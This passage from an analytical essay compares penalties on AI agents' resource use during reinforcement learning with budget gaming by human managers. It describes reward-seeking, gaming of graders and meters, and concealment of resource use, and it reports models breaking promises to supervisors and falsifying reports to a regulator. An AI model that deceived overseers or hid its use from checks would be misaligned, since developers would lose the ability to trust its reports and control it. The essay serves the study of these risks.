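| Always the shortest attempt | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the longest attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the share of flawed fixes near its target, but it solved at most 1.2 percentage points more problems than random choice would have. Most of the method's effect came from adjusting λ, which requires someone to find out after each choice whether the fix was flawed.

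The overseers seem to have helped more when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a MACHIAVELLI game. With a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, with no drop in the agent's reward.

This penalty applies when the agent chooses an action, so it does not change the policy. Training cannot teach the agent to exploit the overseers, but the agent will propose the same harmful actions if someone removes the overseers.

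### Measuring the power of a language-model agent

A training penalty on power would need a measure of power that works on text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents one built to evaluate agents. It estimates empowerment, or how much knowing an agent's action improves a prediction of what happens later. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two doors and stays in the room it enters. If the doors lead to different rooms, its empowerment is 1 bit. If they lead to the same room, its empowerment is zero.

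In one test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a website and log in as an administrator, which it did in 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate of its empowerment averaged 0.154 bits when GPT-4o typed a valid password and −0.112 bits when it typed an invalid one. The estimate therefore reflected the gain in access without any prior information that passwords matter. But true empowerment cannot be negative, so the negative average shows that the estimate has errors.

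Other errors were larger. Agents running on one Qwen model left the test website for the real internet in 40% of their attempts at Reddit tasks, and this irrelevant browsing raised their scores. In a customer-service test, small models called tools that did not exist, and the meter counted the many different error messages that resulted as control.

Empowerment also rose with task success in three of the four kinds of website tested, so a penalty on it would partly penalize competence. Song and colleagues propose using the measure for evaluation and monitoring, and warn that training agents to maximize it could encourage them to game it.

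### Power held by something the agent created

A penalty on an agent's own power may fail to count power held by something the agent has created. Song and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measure, which does not capture an agent's indirect influence over what other agents believe and do.

One reply is that AUP does penalize creating a new program if the program changes what the original agent could achieve. This covers a helper that the agent can direct, but not necessarily one that acts independently.

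Another reply is to measure people's power instead of the agent's, because a loss of human power would count no matter who caused it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes agents that base their decisions on how much people can achieve. This avoids having to decide which programs belong to the agent, but the paper warns that such an agent might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if doing so would increase total human power. Its experiment took place in a grid world. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) shows that developers can train language models toward a similar aim. Its coding assistants learned to increase a programmer's control over the result, and they outperformed the alternatives in tests with a simulated programmer.

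Developers can also require an agent to get permission before it creates another agent. This is simpler than estimating the new agent's power, but it works only if developers can recognize when an agent is creating another.

### Estimated power and counted units

A penalty on power can cover a resource that nobody listed, such as the administrator's password in the GPT-4o test, while a unit charge covers only listed resources. However, a unit charge can be easier to measure. Software can count tool calls exactly, but measuring an agent's power requires estimating what it could do in situations that may never occur.

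Training can teach the policy to exploit errors in that estimate, because a rollout scores higher when the meter underestimates the power the policy gained. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each term developers add to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues first trained the network that estimated the auxiliary scores, then left it unchanged for the remaining 3.9 million steps of training. An agent that reached unfamiliar situations during those steps could have benefited from the network's mistakes. Updating the network during those steps would help, but an agent may find new errors faster than the updates correct them.

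Developers can also add to a list of charges during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read rollouts as training progressed and write penalties for undesirable behavior that the reward seemed to encourage. Another model then applied the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counseling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined. They did not test the method on acquiring resources, where the model would add a penalty only after noticing that an agent had already taken something.

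## Where the comparison fails for policies trained by gradient descent

A manager who dislikes a rule can find a way around it before it takes effect, as the managers of the paper mill in Rumford did when they raised the mill's baseline. Gradient descent instead trains a policy by adjusting a neural network's numerical settings in small steps to make better-scoring rollouts more likely. A trick can become common only after it has appeared in some rollouts, but nobody needs to plan it.

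Some gaming that is common in organizations is therefore unlikely in training, and some needs less to get started than it does among people.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. For a behavior that a rollout either contains or does not, it says:

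change in frequency = covariance of the behavior with reinforcement

Reinforcement here means a rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before the update. The covariance is positive when rollouts that contain the behavior gain probability relative to the others.

Suppose 2% of rollouts contain a trick, and an update multiplies the probability of those rollouts by 1.5. The trick's frequency rises to 3%, and the probability of the other rollouts falls by about 1%. The covariance is 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 = 0.01, which equals the rise of one percentage point in the trick's frequency. If no rollout can contain the trick, the covariance is zero and the frequency stays at 0%.

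The full equation has a second term for traits whose measured value can change as the network changes, such as a pattern of activity inside the network. That term is zero for visible behavior, because a rollout in which the agent rents a machine contains that rental no matter which version of the network produced it.

Over many small updates, a related formula from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation, describes the path:

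growth rate of a behavior's share = share × (its score − average score)

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up the replicator equation as "grow what is above average". It cites Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin's 1997 theorem that a simple learning rule follows this equation over any fixed period as its steps become very small.

If a trick keeps the same advantage over everything else, its odds (the share of rollouts with it divided by the share without it) grow by a constant factor with each update, about 1.52 in the example.

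| Starting share | After 10 updates | After 20 updates | After 40 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 0.4% | 94% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the table, rarity delays a trick by much less than one might expect, but the table assumes that training sees every possible rollout. Actual training sees only a sample, and it cannot reinforce a trick until the trick appears in that sample. With 1,000 rollouts per update, a trick that occurs once in a million rollouts has only about a 4% chance of appearing in the first 40 updates.

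The last row strictly applies only when the trick is impossible, for instance because the training computer has no internet connection. A behavior that is possible but missing from the sample can still become more likely, because all of a network's behaviors depend on the same parameters, and an update that favors one behavior can also favor another.

### Behavior that spreads without helping

Under the Price equation, a behavior can become more common in training because it is correlated with reinforcement, even if it does not cause the reinforcement. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in training "trait hitchhiking".

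The first simulation had 8,192 possible pairs of prompt and response. Each pair had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some pairs had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Most versions included a suggested answer with each question, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The table shows how many runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion.

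| Suggestions that were correct in training | Runs that ended in following wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 6 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the task was within their ability. Copying still spread in some of the runs with suggestions because the copied answers were often correct. Runs with the same reward also ended differently. Three runs per condition are too few to measure how often this happens, but a developer who tests a penalty in a single run could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

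In a third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 patterns of activity inside another model. The changes they calculated from the equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes they measured. But the calculation uses each rollout's probability after the update, so, as they acknowledge, the equation accounts for a change that has already happened and does not forecast the next one.

Their suggested remedy, which they did not test, is to subtract points for an unwanted trait. This is effectively a cost penalty, and hitchhiking affects how quickly it works. Suppose half of all rollouts are careful and earn 8 points, while the rest are careless and earn 4. Renting an extra machine adds nothing to the score, but 80% of the careful rollouts happen to do it, and 20% of the careless ones do. The developers subtract 1 point for renting the machine, and each update makes a kind of rollout 10%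 more common, relative to the others, for every point it scores.

| Updates after the charge begins | Rollouts that rent the machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 50 | 3% |

Rentals rise at first, because training favors careful rollouts and most of them include a rented machine. They fall once careful rollouts without a machine become common enough for training to favor them over those with one. A manager who faced the same charge would stop renting immediately. A developer who saw the early rise might conclude that the charge had failed and abandon it too soon.

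### When a ratchet can arise

Training can produce a ratchet effect, where a policy makes a sacrifice now to get an easier target or a larger budget later, only if the sacrifice and the later benefit count toward the same score.

Suppose an agent has an allowance of 100 units for a task that needs only 60. Its allowance for the next task will be halfway between 100 and the number of units it uses on this one. The first task earns 10 points. The second is harder and earns 10 points if the agent has 100 units, but only 5 if it has fewer. The agent uses its whole allowance on the second task, and it loses 0.05 points for each unit it uses on either task.

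| Use on the first task | Score on the first task | Allowance for the second | Score on the second task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 7 | 80 | 1 | 8 |
| 100 units, 40 of them wasted | 5 | 100 | 5 | 10 |

Training favors waste if the developers treat the two tasks as one rollout and score the total, but it favors saving if they score the tasks separately. With separate scores, rollouts of the second task are compared only with others that start with the same allowance, so none of them gets credit for waste on the first. In Weitzman's formula for the ratchet, separate scoring is like having a manager with an infinite interest rate, for whom an extra unit is worth the full bonus. Developers often give later points less weight, which has an intermediate effect. If the second task counted half as much as the first, saving and waste would tie at 7.5.

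Developers can lengthen this horizon without intending to. Suppose they run ten versions of an agent for three months, let each keep its own allowance, and release the version that completed the most work. This selects for results over three months, including any gained by wasting units to protect an allowance, even if each training update covered only one task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection, in which generations of copies or successive versions of an agent survive according to how people reward them.

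An agent could also hold back without having been rewarded for it in training, just as a new factory director could understand the ratchet before losing a bonus to it. The agent would have to know how its developers set allowances, care about later scores or budgets, and act on that knowledge.

### Do models act on beliefs about their grader?

A grader is whatever process scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can seek reward in this sense without reward hacking. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model sees that it could write a program that merely appears to pass its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and does the work properly.

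A reward-seeking model and one that pursues what its developers intended behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

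| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

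The researchers repeated the exercise with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between those other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

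Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader than the originals. On one style choice, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2.

It is less clear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Højmark and colleagues did not study charges for resources, but their results make it plausible that some agents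 would respond to a penalty as managers do, by economizing where they believe someone is tracking their use.

### Why varied training may matter

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* finds something similar in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

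For example, suppose the developers run 40 updates, and each makes a successful strategy 1.5 times as common relative to the rest. A trick that works on one kind of task starts in 2% of rollouts on that kind. Reasoning about the grader starts in 0.01% of rollouts but works on every kind. If there is one kind of task, both strategies benefit from all 40 updates, so the trick remains 200 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If the updates are split evenly among ten kinds, each kind's trick benefits from four updates, while reasoning about the grader benefits from all 40 and ends up more than 10,000 times as common as any one trick.

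The argument that varied training favors reward-seeking assumes that what a model learns about graders on one kind of task carries over fully to the others. If nothing carried over, variety would give reward-seeking no advantage. But if every task carried the same charge, a habit of using few resources could also spread across tasks. Varied training alone therefore does not determine whether an agent becomes frugal everywhere or only where it expects its resource use to be metered. The outcome also depends on which pattern is more common at the start of training, a factor that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes alongside selection.

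### Is a training reward an incentive?

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that profit shares, performance pay and fines are hard to apply to AI agents. These measures work by aligning people's self-interest with their employer's aims, and AI agents arguably have no self-interest. Developers might be able to give an agent self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own money would have the conflicts of interest that these measures are supposed to solve. Kolt adds that agents often cause harm through incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

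*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) offers the basis for a reply. It treats a model's action and the reward for it as a contract between developer and model, in which a suitable reward steers the model's behavior. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) agrees with Kolt that an AI system has no inherent values, but points out that a badly specified objective can still create competing incentives.

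The disagreement is partly about whether the incentive is applied during training or deployment. Promising a deployed agent a bonus changes its behavior only if its policy already responds to bonuses, whereas subtracting points during training changes the policy whether or not the agent cares about points. A training reward is therefore an incentive in an operational sense, because it makes the behavior that earns it more common. Wang and Huang's multitask model requires only this.

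The language of contracts can still mislead. Stanczak and colleagues say that a model implicitly rejects a contract when it fails to converge on the desired output. But a model may fail to converge because no sampled rollout contained the desired behavior, whereas an employee who rejects a contract has considered its terms. A larger reward might persuade the employee, but it would not help train the model if no rollout ever earned it.

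Kolt's point about competence also applies less during training. A fine does not teach a clerk to read a confusing form. But a cost penalty lowers the score of a rollout that rents a machine by mistake as much as one that rents it deliberately, and training makes both less likely. The penalty helps less in situations unlike the training tasks, which are the ones Kolt has in mind.

### Advantages for the developer

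A developer can estimate how much of a resource a policy would use by saving a copy and running it on the same task hundreds of times, whereas a grid operator cannot rerun a hot afternoon without its payments to see how much power a mill would have used. If the policy's use varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 units, the average over 100 runs will typically be within about 2 units of the true average.

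If the charge exists only in the training score, removing it and rerunning the trained policy will show no difference, because nothing the agent sees has changed. To measure the effect of training with the charge, the developer must compare that policy with one never trained with it. To learn whether the agent behaves differently when it thinks its use is metered, the developer must also change what it believes about the metering. The table shows two possible results for an agent that used 25 units before training with a charge.

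| What the policy learned | Use when it believes a meter is running | Use when it believes nothing is metered |
|---|---|---|
| To use fewer units | 6 | 6 |
| To use fewer units where someone counts them | 6 | 25 |

Telling the agent that the meter is off may not be enough, because it may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that recognized a stated grader preference as a test and deliberately chose against that preference. This is partly why the researchers changed models' beliefs through training.

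Developers also have much better records than Soviet planners did. They can save every command, message and tool call in a rollout instead of relying on the agent's own report. Kolt warns that monitoring fast agents at scale will be expensive, and that AI systems used to monitor them can fail in the same ways. Automatically counting rented machines or processor time avoids much of this expense, but developers can't log what happens on computers they don't control.

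Penalties can also be larger for an agent in training, because it cannot resign or run out of money. An employer who fines people too heavily will lose them, and a company can go bankrupt, as both paper mills in Maine did.

A larger deduction does not always discourage a behavior more. Some training methods, including the one in Soubki and colleagues' simulation, divide each rollout's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight gains 10 points by hiding some of its resource use, the other seven have equal scores, and the chance of detection is 5%.

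| Penalty when caught | Average advantage of hiding, in points | Average advantage after the division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +5 | +2.4 |
| 200 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 400 | −10 | +2.4 |
| 4,000 | −190 | +2.4 |

When the other scores in a group of eight are equal, a single caught rollout always ends up at −2.65, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation by which scores are divided. A single rollout that escapes gets +2.65, and escape is 19 times as likely. Becker's rule that a big enough penalty makes up for a small chance of detection therefore fails here. It fails less badly when the other scores vary, because the division then shrinks the gain from hiding, but a single caught rollout still cannot fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. Developers who rely on rare but heavy penalties should not divide by the standard deviation.

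### Disadvantages for the developer

Training involves far more attempts than any organization can make. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. A firm with 1,000 managers who each made one budget decision a month would need over 8,000 years to make as many decisions. A trick that occurs once in a million attempts might never occur in the firm but would occur about 100 times in a run of that size.

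Developers have some control over this. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviors the reward evaluates. If developers block an unmetered route to resources on the training computers, no rollout can use it successfully, so training cannot reinforce its use. The policy may still try the route later on a computer where it is open.

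Language models also probably know some ways to game charges before reinforcement learning begins, because they have learned from text that describes padded budgets, false invoices and ways to bypass a firewall. A model may therefore produce one of these tricks in an early rollout, while a system that started with random actions might take a very long time to find it. The same text contains accounting rules and condemnations of fraud, so training also has honest behavior to reinforce.

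Fear of disgrace restrains people even when they would gain by cheating. Kolt lists losing the position, legal penalties and informal sanctions as the consequences for a human agent who misbehaves. Training depends only on the score, which includes no equivalent of shame unless the developers add one. Participants in the budgeting experiments who gave up money to report honestly still had their scruples in the next round. If honesty lowers a policy's score, each update makes honest rollouts a little rarer.

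Finally, all copies of an agent share its flaws. Suppose each of 10,000 managers has an independent 1% chance of discovering a loophole. About 100 will find it, and the firm can plan for roughly that loss. If instead there is a 1% chance that an agent learned to use the loophole in training, probably none of its 10,000 copies will use it, but all of them might. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but the worst case for the agents is 100 times that. *Alignment by Socialization* makes a related point about survival: when every copy faces the same circumstances, having more copies does not spread the risk. However, a developer can find a shared flaw by examining a few copies and fix it in all of them with one update.

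### What each kind of gaming would need

The table shows when selection alone could make each behavior from the earlier cases more common, and what a model that understood its training could add.

| Behavior | Each task scored separately | Several tasks in one score | If the model acts on beliefs about its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | Yes, if supplies can run out during the task | Yes | It could prepare for shortages it has never met |
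| Concealment | Yes, if the meter misses something | Yes | It could hide use only where it expects a check |
| Padding | Yes, if the request sets the allowance | Yes | It could ask for more to protect later budgets |
| Year-end spending | Only if extra use raises the score | Yes, if leftover units expire | It could spend to avoid a later cut |
| Baseline inflation | No | Yes, if early use sets a later baseline | It could raise the baseline deliberately |

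Hoarding needs the least, because an unreliable tool and a low charge for spare units are enough for training to favor it.

An official with a secret bank account knows it is secret, but a policy can begin concealing its resource use by accident, because a rollout that happens to use an unmetered computer gets the same advantage as one that chooses it to escape the charge. Lying about resource use requires more, because some rollouts must contain the lie and score higher for it. The results for the late version of o3 suggest that a belief about the grader can be enough to prompt deception in some models.

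An agent can learn to pad its requests only if they affect what it gets. Rollouts that ask for too little fail, so training will raise requests until the charge for asking for more offsets the lower risk of failure. In the logs, this can look like budgetary slack even if the agent has no private estimate of its needs to exaggerate. Padding to influence next month's budget is a ratchet effect and requires the longer horizon.

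An agent would learn a year-end rush only if its last purchases raised its score or coincided with something that did. This could happen when several tasks share an expiring allowance, because the agent would lose nothing by spending units left over from the early tasks on small improvements to the last one.

Baseline inflation depends most on the horizon, because selection alone favors it only when the tasks where the agent wastes resources and the task where it benefits count toward the same score. If the baseline is the average resource use of the other rollouts in the same group, a wasteful rollout raises the baseline only for its competitors. If every rollout becomes equally wasteful, none gains, and the first to use less scores higher.
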